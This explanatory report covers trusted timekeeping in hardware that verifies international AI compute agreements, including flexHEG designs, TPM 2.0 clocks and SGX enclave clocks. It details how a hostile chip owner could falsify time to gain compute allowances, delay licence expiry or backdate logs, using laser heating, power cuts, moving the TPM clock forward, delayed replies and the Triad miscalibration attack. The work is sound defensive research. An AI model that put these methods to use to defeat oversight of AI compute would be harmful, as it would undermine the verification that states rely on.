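# Trusted time in AI verification hardware: rate limits, licence expiry, log dates and location checks

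## Why does a verification device need to know the time?

AI verification hardware lets one party check how another uses its AI chips. Researchers have proposed it for domestic regulation, export controls and, above all, international agreements, in which states might cap the size of training runs or require tests before anyone deploys a model widely. Much of this hardware does not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, Ansari graded on-chip counting of operations "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

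Several of the functions proposed for verification devices depend on time, such as limiting computing per week, stopping a chip when its licence runs out, dating log entries and helping to show where a chip is. The clock sits in a building that belongs to the party under inspection, which may gain if the clock is wrong. If that party could be trusted, any cheap clock could handle most of these functions.

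The standard case in this literature is a pair of rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the example of the United States and China, each checking that the other keeps a bilateral agreement, and treats well-resourced states as the main threat. The prover is the state that operates the AI chips and must show that it keeps the agreement. The verifier is the state that checks. In a bilateral agreement, each state would play both roles. The verification device is a chip, module or sealed unit at the prover's site that measures, limits or reports on AI computing. In the simplest version of the problem, the verifier sees only what this device reports, so if a log entry is dated 3 March, the verifier has nothing to check that date against.

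The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design that recurs throughout the field. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the engineering options for it. A flexHEG has two main parts. The Guarantee Processor is a small, auditable computer that monitors the AI chip and checks whether the rules are being followed. The secure enclosure is a casing that reveals physical tampering or disables the chip in response to it.

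### What the verifier has to trust

Every function added to a device enlarges its trusted base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly before anyone can believe the device's reports or rely on its limits. A device that only counts operations needs a correct counter, memory that keeps the count, and a secret key to sign the result. If the device also has a calendar, the verifier must trust an oscillator, the battery that keeps it running through a power cut, the circuit that detects a dead battery, the procedure that set the date at the factory, and whatever channel corrects the date later. A prover can falsify the date by defeating any one of these.

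Buyers of ordinary electronics trust the manufacturer, but rival states may not be able to. Petrie and Aarne warn that states under verification may help design and make the device, and could plant subtle weaknesses in it, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one specific kind of laser attack. They acknowledge that such flaws may be very hard to guard against with confidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into AI chips, and consider using separate devices vetted by both sides instead.

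Vetting has limits too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single inspection technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might change the chemical doping of a few transistors or swap a die inside the chip package, and nobody can patch that after deployment. The paper therefore proposes a gateway with no processor that both sides must trust. The gateway sends the verifier hashes (short fingerprints) of a data centre's traffic over an optical fibre, and a passive splitter lets the prover watch the same fibre. Each side can timestamp the hashes on arrival, so neither has to trust a clock inside the gateway.

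### Oscillators, counters and dates

A digital clock starts with an oscillator, a part that produces a signal at a regular rate. In most computers it is a quartz crystal. A counter adds one for every cycle of the signal. As Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of clock security, the counter starts when the system powers up and it counts cycles, so its value is neither a number of seconds nor a date. Software makes a date of it with two further facts, the oscillator's frequency and a starting time from outside:

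device time = T₀ + N / f

Here T₀ is the starting time, N is the number of cycles since then, and f is the frequency the software assumes. Any of the three can be wrong. If the software assumes ten million cycles a second and the crystal delivers 9.9 million, the device loses one hour in every hundred. If somebody supplies a false T₀, the clock can show last year's date even when it runs at exactly the right speed. A real-time clock keeps the date while the rest of the machine is off, usually with its own small oscillator and battery.

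Calendar time is the date and time of day, measured from an agreed starting point; many computers count from 1 January 1970. Elapsed time is the duration between two events. A device can measure elapsed time with an oscillator and a counter as long as the power stays on. To keep calendar time, it also needs someone to supply the date and time when the counter started, because it cannot work that out by counting.

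Order is a weaker requirement than either. A device can establish that one event came before another without an oscillator, using only some cryptography and a little protected memory. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message. A nonce is a fresh random number that is used only once. If the verifier sends a nonce and receives a signed reply containing it, the device must have produced the reply after the verifier chose the number.

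A monotonic counter is a stored number that can go up but never down, even after a power cut. Petrie and Aarne describe how computers already use this idea for rollback protection, running only firmware whose version number exceeds a value in secure memory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to licences, which carry rising numbers so that a chip can reject old ones. However, a monotonic counter does not measure duration. If it reads 7 at one inspection and 8 at the next, an inspector can tell that one event happened in between, but not whether it happened yesterday or last spring.

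### Four properties and three attacks

A trusted local clock is a clock inside the device that the verifier relies on although the prover holds the device. What would make one sound? Nasrullah and Anwar give four properties of an ideal clock:

- It is monotonic, so it never goes backwards.
- It runs at a constant frequency.
- Its frequency matches that of a reference clock.
- It counts from the same starting date as the reference clock.

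Let C(t) be the device's reading when the reference clock shows t. If the device's clock starts at the wrong time and runs at a steady but wrong rate, then C(t) = a + bt, where a is the offset and b is the rate. A perfect clock has a = 0 and b = 1, and a clock with b = 1.01 gains one per cent. A weekly limit depends almost entirely on b, because only the length of the week matters, while a date depends on both a and b.

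Nasrullah and Anwar sort attacks on clocks into three classes by the properties they violate. In a time travel attack, the clock jumps backwards or forwards. In a time warping attack, it runs faster or slower than the reference, and the gap grows for as long as the attack lasts. An increased uncertainty attack leaves the long-run rate roughly right but makes single readings unreliable, so a clock that was accurate to a millisecond may become accurate only to a second.

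One of their cases resembles the problem of a verification log. A bidder accepts unfavourable clauses in an electronic contract to beat its rivals. Before signing, it sets its device's clock back to a time before the clauses were added. If the other side misses the discrepancy, the false date on the genuine signature later supports the bidder's claim that it never agreed to them. A prover whose device signs log entries could backdate them in the same way.

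The survey's threat model covers attackers who have physical access to the device, can run privileged code on it, or control a network device between the clock and its time server. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, earlier research mostly attributes attacks to adversaries on the network. A prover has more access than that, because it houses the device, administers the servers around it and owns the cable. It could warm the clock's crystal with a laser, cut the power, or hold back a genuine time message until the message is out of date. It may also prefer small errors to large ones, because clocks drift even without tampering and a state that wants to cheat in secret needs an innocent explanation.

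### What the proposals ask for

Designers of verification hardware ask for a clock. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) lists a real-time clock among the inputs to its compliance processor. It says that tamper detection should cover the clock and that the clock should resist clock-specific attacks. It also mentions a "cryptographically verified timestamp" as an input for checking rules, and a requirement to hold a non-expired licence for computations of a certain size.

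In the 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne list "accurate timekeeping" third in a table of 25 design goals, because the device must support time-based guarantees. They say the Guarantee Processor should ideally have a reliable real-time clock. They also describe a licence scheme in which the processor blocks the AI chip once it has run too long without a new licence, "as measured by a secure real-time clock or cycle counter". They acknowledge in a footnote that the two are not equivalent, because with a cycle counter an operator could secretly leave a chip idle and save up usage time.

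Neither document explains how to build the clock. The memo suggests techniques for other parts, such as a conductive mesh or radio sensing to detect intrusion and nanothermite (a reactive material) to destroy the chip, but for the clock it gives only the requirement. Petrie and Aarne don't quantify "accurate". Their plan for developing the Guarantee Processor allows 10 to 40 person-years for the design. Its list of features includes secure boot, a random number generator, protection against voltage glitches and enough memory for months of logs, but not a clock.

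Perhaps the designers regard the clock as a standard part that any engineer can add, which would be reasonable for most products. But O'Gara and colleagues note that past work on chip security has largely aimed to protect users, whereas here the users themselves may be the attackers. Standard clock chips were designed with that earlier aim.

Other proposals assume that the device can keep track of time but say little about it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes commitments that a chip's owner cannot remove for some period, and simple fallback rules that take over when a licence expires. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), an offline licence encodes "a budget and expiry" that the chip enforces without network contact. If the expiry is a date, the chip needs a local way to tell when that date has arrived. O'Gara and colleagues think location checks that use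 satellites may need a secure clock near the chip, to defend against attackers who record a signal and replay it later.

A device can enforce some time-based rules without measuring time itself. Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run, which a developer could evade by feeding the result of one run into the next. They propose a compulsory wait of, say, three months before outside data may enter the system. The developer would then need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations, so the wait effectively acts as a rate limit. The device does not need to measure the three months, because an auditor can attest to having seen the hash of the data that long ago, or the hash can appear in the history of a public blockchain.

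### Which error helps a cheating prover?

The four functions in the table come from the proposals above. The precision figures and the last column are inferences from how each function uses time, not published findings.

| Function | Kind of time | Precision needed | Error that helps a cheating prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit, such as operations per week | Elapsed time | About one per cent, or an hour or two in a week | A fast clock |
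| Licence expiry | Calendar time, or elapsed time since the licence began | Hours to a day for a licence of three months | A slow clock, or one that stops or resets to an earlier time |
| Log date | Calendar time, sometimes only order | Minutes to days, depending on the rule | Either a fast or a slow clock |
| Location check | Elapsed time between a signal and its reply | About a millisecond for every 100 km | A slow clock, if the chip times its own signals |

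A device with a weekly limit releases a new allowance whenever its clock has advanced by a week. If the clock runs ten per cent fast, the prover collects about 57 allowances a year instead of 52. If the clock runs slow, a licence expires late, and if the clock falls back to an earlier time at every power cut, the licence may never expire.

Whether an early or a late date in a log helps the prover depends on what the prover wants to hide. An early date can make a forbidden training run appear to have happened before the agreement took effect, and a late one can make it appear to have happened after the date of a permit. A clock that runs at the wrong speed also distorts recorded durations. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. If the clock runs ten per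 cent slow, the registry records a ten-hour run as nine hours.

Unlike the other uses, a location check may not depend on the chip's clock at all. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a challenge and uses its own clock to measure the delay before the signed reply. A slow chip clock helps a cheater only if the chip does the timing, because the clock then counts fewer ticks while the signal travels and the chip seems nearer than it is. Light covers roughly 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 km away.

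When one clock serves several functions, a timing error that helps the prover with one can also hurt it with another. A prover that speeds the clock up by ten per cent to gain allowances brings the end of a 90-day licence forward to day 82. The verifier, using its own clock, would see the renewal request arrive eight days early. This gives some protection, but not much against a prover that can change the clock's speed at will. It could run the clock fast for one month and slow for the next two, so that the renewal falls due on the right day. The total number of allowances would then be correct, but the prover would have used most of them early, which a weekly limit is meant to prevent.

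## How do device clocks keep time, and how can they be made wrong?

A device clock is a chain of parts, and a fault in any of them can change the time it reports. Some of these parts are inside the main chip, and others are beside it on the circuit board, where the prover can reach them more easily.

### From a crystal to a date

Timekeeping starts with an oscillator. A quartz crystal is hard to build into silicon, so it normally sits in its own case on the circuit board. An on-chip oscillator, made only from transistors and other ordinary chip parts, is cheaper and harder for an attacker to reach, but its rate varies much more from one chip to the next.

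Processors run faster than crystals vibrate, so the chip contains a frequency multiplier. This circuit generates a fast signal, divides its frequency by a set number, and adjusts the signal until the result matches the crystal's frequency. With the multiplier set to 40, a 25 MHz crystal gives a 1 GHz signal. If the crystal runs one per cent slow, so does the multiplier's output, because the crystal is its only reference.

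A counter then counts the cycles. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), which specifies a security component for computers, gives an example with a 10 MHz oscillator. The counter moves the clock forward by one second every ten million cycles. If the oscillator actually runs at 8.5 MHz, the counter must do this every 8.5 million cycles instead, or the clock will run slow.

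According to Nasrullah and Anwar, software updates the stored date and time at each system tick, an interrupt that recurs at regular intervals. If a program requests the time between ticks, the software uses the counter to calculate the time since the last tick and adds it to the stored time. Somebody who can delay the ticks can therefore introduce errors.

The main counter stops when the power goes off, so at the next start the software reads the date from the battery-backed real-time clock. A prover who wants the device to start with a false date may therefore need to change only the real-time clock.

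On a typical board, the multiplier and the main counter are inside the main chip, while the crystals, the battery and often the real-time clock are outside it. Petrie and Aarne say that signals that stay within the main chip would be much harder for attackers to modify. They also think that add-on parts would be easier to separate from an AI chip than built-in ones. Both points favour using an on-chip oscillator for the clock, although it is the least accurate kind.

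### How far an honest clock drifts

Engineers give the rate error of a good oscillator in parts per million. A typical figure for ordinary quartz is 20 parts per million, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock gains or loses

86,400 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 1.728 seconds a day

That comes to 12 seconds in a week, about two and a half minutes over a 90-day licence, and 10.5 minutes in a year.

A weekly computing limit can tolerate a clock error of one per cent, or 10,000 parts per million, and the error of ordinary quartz is 500 times smaller. Keeping log dates correct to the minute is more demanding, but the same crystal could do so for about five weeks without correction.

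| Oscillator | Where Nasrullah and Anwar list it | Rate error | Error after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip oscillator | Not listed | Up to 15 per cent | 13.5 days |
| Ordinary quartz | Smart homes, body sensors | About 20 parts per million | 2.6 minutes |
| Temperature-compensated quartz | Data centres, mobile networks | About 2 parts per million | 16 seconds |
| Chip-scale atomic clock | Underwater surveillance networks | About 1 part per billion | 8 milliseconds |

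The 15 per cent in the first row is the error the Trusted Computing Group allows, and many on-chip oscillators do better. The other three rates are rough engineering figures, not results from the survey. A temperature-compensated oscillator measures its temperature and corrects for the effect on the crystal. A chip-scale atomic clock adjusts a crystal to match a natural frequency of atoms in a small cell of vapour.

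Nasrullah and Anwar are much more pessimistic about quartz. They write that cheap crystals may drift by several minutes a day, and oven-controlled ones, which are kept at a constant temperature, by a few seconds. Three minutes a day is about 2,100 parts per million, a hundred times the usual figure for a cheap crystal. Their survey includes no measurements to support either number. Even so, a clock that gained three minutes a day would be only 21 minutes fast after a week, an error of well under one per cent.

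Drift without tampering is therefore not a serious obstacle for weekly limits or licence expiry, and a better oscillator would help little with either. An atomic clock would help a device that had to keep an accurate date for years without outside correction. A hostile owner could still interfere with it, because atomic clocks also respond to temperature, as Nasrullah and Anwar point out. They also lose the date if their power fails.

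### What a hostile owner can change

The prover could replace the crystal's signal with its own. The counter adds up whatever cycles reach it, so the prover can choose almost any rate the circuits accept. This gives the prover far more control than heating or cooling the crystal does.

Temperature has a small effect on quartz. For the crystals in most real-time clocks, engineers use a simple approximation:

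loss in parts per million ≈ 0.035 × (T − 25)²

Here T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 85 °C the clock runs slow by about 126 parts per million, or 11 seconds a day. That is about one-eightieth of the error that would matter for a weekly limit, and a prover who wants extra allowances would need the clock to run fast.

A laser can heat a crystal much more selectively. Nasrullah and Anwar describe work by Kohei and colleagues, who found that an oscillator's frequency changed with the power of a laser shining on it. Kohei's team used the effect to extract cryptographic keys, but Nasrullah and Anwar argue that an attacker could use it to make a clock run at the wrong speed without leaving any digital trace. They say the frequency would change "substantially" but give no figure, so it's unclear whether a laser could produce an error of one per cent for weeks at a time.

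Changes in voltage alter the rate of an on-chip oscillator, and a voltage that is too low can make a processor calculate wrongly or skip instructions. Nasrullah and Anwar note that a fault while the software is updating the clock can corrupt the stored time. The resulting error is mostly random, so it is of limited use to a prover who wants exactly one extra allowance. Petrie and Aarne describe a more useful fault, in which a brief voltage disturbance while the device checks the signature on its firmware can make the check pass when it should fail. The device then runs the prover's own firmware, which can report any time the prover chooses.

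Cutting the power stops the main counter, and removing the battery stops the real-time clock as well. When power returns, the device has to start from some value, such as zero, a factory date or the last saved time. All of these are in the past, so unless the device detects the gap, its licence expires late.

Privileged software can change the time without touching the hardware. Nasrullah and Anwar describe several ways:

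- Modern processors change speed to save energy. Software with enough privileges can change the speed without informing the clock, which then converts cycles to seconds with an outdated frequency. The attacker can control the size of the error precisely.
- Many processors protect the counter itself from being overwritten but add an adjustable offset to it, so that several operating systems can share a machine. Changing the offset moves the time backwards or forwards.
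- Operating systems have a normal command for setting the clock, because they need to correct it from the network. Anyone who gains control of the system can use it too.

A prover that administers its own servers can do any of this without breaking into them. A verification device should therefore keep its clock on a separate processor that the prover does not administer. The prover would then have to find a bug in that processor's software, and simpler software probably has fewer bugs. Nasrullah and Anwar count 1,198 vulnerabilities discovered in the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical. For FreeRTOS, a small operating system for simple devices, they count 14, four of them critical. Part of the gap may be because more people look for bugs in Linux, so the figures are only a rough guide.

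Finally, a manufacturer could build in a fault from the start. The counter could pass every test and later count an extra cycle for every hundred, so the clock would run one per cent fast even if the crystal, battery and software were all sound.

### Defences and what they miss

The table lists a defence for each fault. The enclosure comes from the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, and the Trusted Platform Module already has a restart counter. The other defences are general engineering measures, and the last column is inferred.

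| Fault | Defence | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The prover replaces or alters the frequency reference | A monitor that compares it with a second oscillator | Small changes, and changes that affect both |
| Unusual temperature or voltage | Sensors that stop the device outside a safe range | Small errors within the range |
| Access to the crystal, real-time clock or battery | A secure enclosure around all of them | Heating, cooling or cutting power from outside |
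| Loss of power | A record that the clock stopped, and a count of restarts | Hiding how long the power was off |
| Software rewrites the date or the assumed frequency | A separate processor that runs only signed firmware | Using bugs in that firmware |
| A flaw from the factory | Inspection, and parts from different suppliers | Flaws that inspectors miss |

The flexHEG memo considers power loss for the whole device. It calls for batteries, and possibly a power supply during shipping, so that the device's protective functions do not depend on external power. It also suggests fail-safes, such as a self-destruct mechanism that triggers when it loses power.

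As a milder fail-safe, a device that finds its clock has stopped could treat the licence as expired and block computing until somebody supplies the date. Removing the battery would then gain the prover nothing. However, honest operators have battery failures too, and a bad batch could stop many chips at once. For this kind of reason, Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare.

A frequency monitor compares two oscillators by counting the cycles of both over the same interval. If the counts are N₁ and N₂ and the frequencies are f₁ and f₂, then

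N₁ / N₂ = f₁ / f₂

If the prover speeds up the first oscillator by ten per cent, the ratio of its frequency to the second oscillator's rises by ten per cent, and the monitor can raise an alarm. The monitor needs a third oscillator to identify which one is wrong, and this works only as long as the other two are accurate.

The alarm has to allow for normal variation between the oscillators. Suppose the second oscillator is on-chip and may be 15 per cent out. An alarm set at 15 per cent would miss a quartz clock that ran ten per cent fast, which is enough for five extra weekly allowances a year. The manufacturer could narrow the margin by measuring the ratio between the two oscillators' frequencies in each device at the factory, although the on-chip oscillator would still vary with temperature and voltage.

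The margin also limits how much the prover can gain. If the alarm goes off at one per cent, the prover can collect at most about half an extra weekly allowance in a year, and the verifier could cancel that out by setting the limit one per cent lower. An agreement can therefore tolerate a small error with a known bound.

What comparison misses is a change that affects every oscillator equally. If both run ten per cent fast, the ratio stays the same and the monitor finds nothing wrong. This could happen for several reasons:

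- Both signals may come from the same crystal through different multipliers, so they are not independent at all.
- Two crystals of the same type respond to temperature in much the same way, so heating the whole device shifts them together.
- If one company designed both counters, it could make both gain the same amount. It could also design the monitor to ignore a difference.

Using different kinds of oscillator helps with the first two, because quartz and an on-chip circuit respond differently to heat and voltage. For the third, each state could supply one oscillator and one counter, and the device could stop if the two clocks disagreed. The prover could not then speed up its own clock without stopping the device. But both clocks would sit in the prover's building, and either supplier could halt the device by making its part fail.

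Comparing the rates of two oscillators also doesn't check the date. After a power cut, both can run at exactly the right speed while the clock is a month behind.

### The Trusted Platform Module's clock

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that stores keys and signs reports about a computer's state. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes its specification. Earlier TPMs had no real clock. They counted ticks from the start of a session, usually the last time the machine started, and attached a nonce to identify the session (Segall, *Other TPM Features*). A verifier could compare two readings from the same session, but had no common scale for readings from different sessions.

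TPM 2.0 has a more complete design. It keeps two values in milliseconds, called Time and Clock. Time counts how long the timing circuit has had power and resets to zero when the power is lost. Clock advances with Time but resumes from a saved value after a restart. Software can move Clock forward, for instance to make up for hours when the machine was off, but moving it back requires installing a new owner. These details come from the 2019 revision, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a newer version from March 2026, which may differ.

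The weak point is that the saved value can be out of date. Frequent writes wear out some kinds of memory, so the specification lets a TPM save Clock as rarely as once every 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. If a TPM saves Clock at 10:00 and loses power without warning at 11:09, Clock resumes from 10:00 when the TPM restarts and repeats times it has already reported.

A flag called Safe shows whether a reading of the TPM's Clock might be a repeat. The designers chose this over making Clock skip ahead after each power cut, as the TPM does with some other stored values, because each skip would push Clock into the future and nobody could then set it back to the right time. Two counters record interruptions. The reset count goes up when the TPM starts afresh, and the restart count goes up after events such as waking from suspension. Signed reports include Clock, the flag and both counts.

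| Event | Clock | Safe flag | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly shutdown, then a fresh start | Continues from where it stopped | Normally set | Reset or restart count rises |
| Sudden power cut | Falls back by up to about 70 minutes | Off until the next save | Reset count rises |
| Suspension | Loses the time spent suspended if the timing circuit is off | Normally set | Restart count rises |
| Software moves Clock forward | Jumps ahead | No warning | No change |
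| New owner | Returns to zero | Set | Both counts return to zero |

After a power cut, the verifier can tell that there was an interruption and that Clock may have repeated earlier readings, but not how long the power was off. If the prover shuts the machine down properly, leaves it off for a month and doesn't correct Clock afterwards, the next log entry's timestamp will be a month behind. The Safe flag can still be set, because Clock has not repeated any earlier reading.

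The specification's assurance that nobody can forge a timestamp to show a time in the past means only that, until the owner changes, Clock will not return to a reading it has already given without a warning. Clock can still fall behind the calendar. The TPM puts entries in the right order and shows where there may be a break, but dating them requires information from outside the TPM.

The permitted rate error is also large. The specification requires Clock to run within 15 per cent of the true rate, and software can adjust the rate by up to another 15 per cent. The two errors multiply, so the Trusted Computing Group puts the worst case at 32.5 per cent fast or slow. With an error that large, a fast clock would release about 69 weekly allowances a year instead of 52, and a slow clock would extend a 90-day licence to about 133 days.

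Some TPMs may not have a hardware clock. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft standard for personal computers, allows manufacturers to build a TPM in hardware, firmware or software. Trusted Firmware's *TPM 2.0 service* (2025) uses a software counter that goes up by one with each query, however much time has passed since the last one. The project lists this as a limitation, and a verifier would have to know about it before relying on a signed reading.

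The Trusted Computing Group's security analysis assumes that nobody attacks the TPM physically, but the group accepts that an adversary who controls the computer can still effectively stop time. The adversary runs the machine for less than the interval between saves of Clock, then cuts the power without an orderly shutdown, so Clock keeps repeating the same stretch. A prover could in principle split a long training run into hour-long pieces this way, saving its work between them. Ninety days of computing would need 2,160 restarts, and a verifier who saw the reset count would notice them. An offline device would need its own rule, and the group suggests allowing, for example, 20 minutes of use or two reboots.

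A prover with a weekly limit would have an easier method, because the computer's owner can move Clock forward by any amount. The prover could skip a week whenever it wanted another allowance. Neither count records the jump, but a careful verifier might notice it by comparing Clock with Time, because the command that moves Clock doesn't change Time. If the gap between the two changes while the power stays on, somebody has moved Clock. A restart also changes the gap, so the prover could hide the jump by restarting the machine.

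The TPM's one-way clock suits its original purpose. A company that manages its own computers wants to stop expired keys from working again, and it has no reason to set its clocks ahead. In a verification device, the prover should not be allowed to set the clock. But the clock still loses time whenever its power is off, so someone other than the prover must be able to correct it.

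## What happened when researchers tried to give secure processors a trusted clock?

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. It is the closest thing to a verification device that researchers have tested, because it runs code for somebody else while the owner controls everything around it. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), runs protected programs called enclaves. An enclave can prove to a distant party which code it is running, so a customer can send it secrets without trusting the machine's owner.

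This protection does not extend to time. The owner's operating system controls when the enclave runs and can pause it for a second or a month. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) states that the enclave cannot determine how long the pause lasted, and that the operating system may have overwritten the enclave's counter in the meantime. Readings from any clock outside the enclave also pass through the operating system, which can hold them back.

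Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) sorted clocks for enclaves into four classes by how well they resist an attacker. In the weakest class, the only guarantee is that the readings always go up. In the second, the clock is sound but remote, so an attacker can delay its readings. In the third, the attacker has to interrupt the enclave to cause a delay, and in the strongest, the attacker can't cause a delay.

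Most of these studies assume an attacker who works only through software. This attacker controls the operating system, the network and perhaps the hypervisor (a program that runs several virtual computers on one machine), but doesn't replace crystals or open chips. Fernandez and colleagues also exclude attacks that extract an enclave's secrets through side effects such as memory timing. A state with a laboratory could try all of these methods. Attacks that work in these studies would probably work for a state too, but it might also get past defences that the studies found effective.

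### Intel's clock and its removal

SGX has no clock of its own. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, a 2017 Intel white paper by Cen and Zhang, describes how enclaves got the time from the management engine, a small separate processor with a battery-backed clock. An enclave sent its request over an encrypted session to a second enclave, written by Intel, which passed it to the management engine over another encrypted session. The reply gave the number of seconds since an arbitrary starting point and a random value that changed if the clock had restarted, for example after a battery change.

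One intended use was enforcing licence expiry on offline computers. Cen and Zhang mention media licences with an expiry date, and Intel supplied a sample program for such time limits. The function gave only elapsed time, so a program that needed the date had to get it from a trusted server. If the random value changed between two readings, the program was supposed to ignore the interval between them.

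The random value did not reveal a late reply. In a delay attack, the operating system could collect a reading at 10:00 and deliver it at 11:00, and the enclave would treat it as current. On Intel's support forum, user SunnySun asked whether the function was vulnerable to this attack, and support staff recommended comparing the random values from two readings. That comparison doesn't detect a late reply from a sound clock. Nasrullah and Anwar list the function as vulnerable to delay attacks.

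Intel removed the function from its Linux software in 2020 but kept it on Windows 10. Intel's support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* notes that some cloud providers use a remote time source instead. *T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) found no official reason for the removal. Intel staff explained on the forum that computer makers had to accept a licence for the service, which they could do when installing Windows at the factory but not for Linux. Intel also says that enclaves on server hardware cannot use the service.

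None of these reasons is about how well the clock worked. An agreement that depended on one manufacturer's clock could lose it for similarly mundane reasons. Also, most AI chips are in servers, where this clock was never available.

TimeSeal, a design from 2019, built on Intel's function. The function counted in whole seconds, so TimeSeal added program threads inside the enclave that counted quickly between readings. An operating system could slow the count by pausing a thread, so TimeSeal ran several threads and hid which one kept the time, as Hamidy and colleagues explain. Its designers reported a resolution finer than a millisecond, with errors limited to milliseconds under attack. But TimeSeal still relied on Intel's management engine, and it lost its time source on Linux when Intel removed the function there.

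*Aurora* (2018) read several of the computer's hardware clocks and treated it as an attack if any of them went backwards. Fernandez and colleagues object that an attacker who controls all the clocks can falsify them while keeping each one moving forwards.

### T3E borrows a clock from a security chip

T3E gets its time from the computer's TPM. The enclave first obtains the date from an outside time authority, takes a reading from the TPM, and stores the difference. It then requests a signed reading from the TPM at regular intervals, with a nonce so that the operating system can't replay an old reading. The user has to trust the enclave, the TPM and, at the start, the time authority.

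Between readings, T3E's clock stands still. Hamidy and colleagues measured how long a reading took on three machines, and the averages ranged from about 30 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the machine and the signature method. A busy program needs the time much more often than that, so T3E lets it use each reading several times, up to a limit:

maximum uses = time between TPM readings / time between the program's requests

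If a reading takes 300 milliseconds and the program normally requests the time every three milliseconds, the limit is 100 requests. If the operating system holds back the next reading, the program will soon halt, and its users should notice the slowdown.

This works only if somebody is watching for delays. Fernandez and colleagues point out that an attacker who can stop the client from giving up on a slow operation can delay it for as long as they like. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, add that the right limit depends on the program, its workload and the hardware, and that the TPM's large rate error affects T3E too.

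Hamidy and colleagues accept that T3E may not suit programs that seldom need the time, and a verification device could easily run such a program. If the device checked its licence once an hour, a limit of 100 uses per reading would let one reading last more than four days. With a limit of one use, every check would need a new reading, but the prover could still deliver it late. The delay would hurt the prover only if the device blocked computing while it waited.

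### Triad lets enclaves correct one another

Triad uses three enclaves on a local network and an outside time authority. Each enclave reads its processor's timestamp counter, which newer versions of SGX let it do without leaving the protected area. The operating system cannot change the counter while the enclave is running, but it can do so during an interruption. A flag tells the enclave that an interruption has occurred. The enclave answers a request for the time as follows:

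1. If there has been no interruption since its last reading, it returns the time from its own counter.
2. If there has been one, it requests the time from the other two enclaves.
3. If those two have also just had an interruption, it contacts the time authority.

An enclave adopts another enclave's time only if that time is later than its own last reading. Otherwise it keeps its own time and adds the smallest possible step. This prevents the clock from going backwards and means that an enclave with the latest time doesn't have to contact the authority after every interruption.

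Triad also checks the timestamp counter's speed. The enclave counts how many additions the processor performs in two milliseconds and shuts down if the result differs from the counter's by more than five per cent.

Triad's users have to trust SGX, the time authority and the service that distributes the encryption keys. Fernandez and colleagues claim that it provides Alder's third class of protection, even if the attacker controls the operating system on every machine. They tested Triad only without an attack, and measured average errors of 0.42, 0.08 and 0.18 milliseconds on the three clocks. The largest single error was 28 milliseconds. A reading from the time authority took about 143 milliseconds, but one 500-second run needed only one reading.

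### How one wrong clock moved the others

Bettinger and colleagues tested Triad under attack. Its code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description. They ran three nodes (each an enclave and the system around it) and a time authority on one 32-core machine, and gave the attacker control of the third node's operating system. Without an attack, the nodes could supply the time for more than 98 per cent of a 30-minute run and up to 99.9 per cent of an eight-hour run.

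The attack targets how a node measures the speed of its counter. The node sends the authority two kinds of message, one requesting an immediate reply and the other a reply after one second. It counts the ticks until each reply arrives and takes the difference as the number of ticks in a second. The messages are encrypted, but the attacker can tell them apart by how long the replies take.

The counter ran at 2,900 MHz. When the attacker delayed the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds, the node assigned 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks to one second:

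2,900 × 1.1 = 3,190 MHz

The clock then ran slow and lost 91 milliseconds every second. Delaying the immediate replies had the opposite effect:

2,900 × 0.9 = 2,610 MHz

That clock gained 113 milliseconds every second. The attacker caused this just by delaying messages, which made the counter's assumed frequency wrong. The counter itself ran correctly throughout, so Triad's speed check found no fault.

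The slow clock affected only the attacked node. When that node was interrupted often, it kept returning to its neighbours' time and fell at most about 150 milliseconds behind. With few interruptions, it seldom checked their time, so the error kept growing. The owner's operating system controls most interruptions and can keep them rare. Triad's designers had worried instead about an attacker who adds interruptions, and had tuned Linux to reduce them.

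The fast clock spread to the honest nodes. For the first 104 seconds, Bettinger and colleagues kept interruptions rare on the two honest nodes, whose clocks stayed close to the correct time. The researchers then made interruptions frequent. After each one, the honest nodes requested the time from their neighbours and adopted the attacked node's time because it was later than their own. Both clocks jumped forward by around 35 milliseconds at 104 seconds, and jumped again after further interruptions. Any other honest node that consulted these two would have jumped forward too. Bettinger and colleagues conclude that one compromised machine can push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far ahead.

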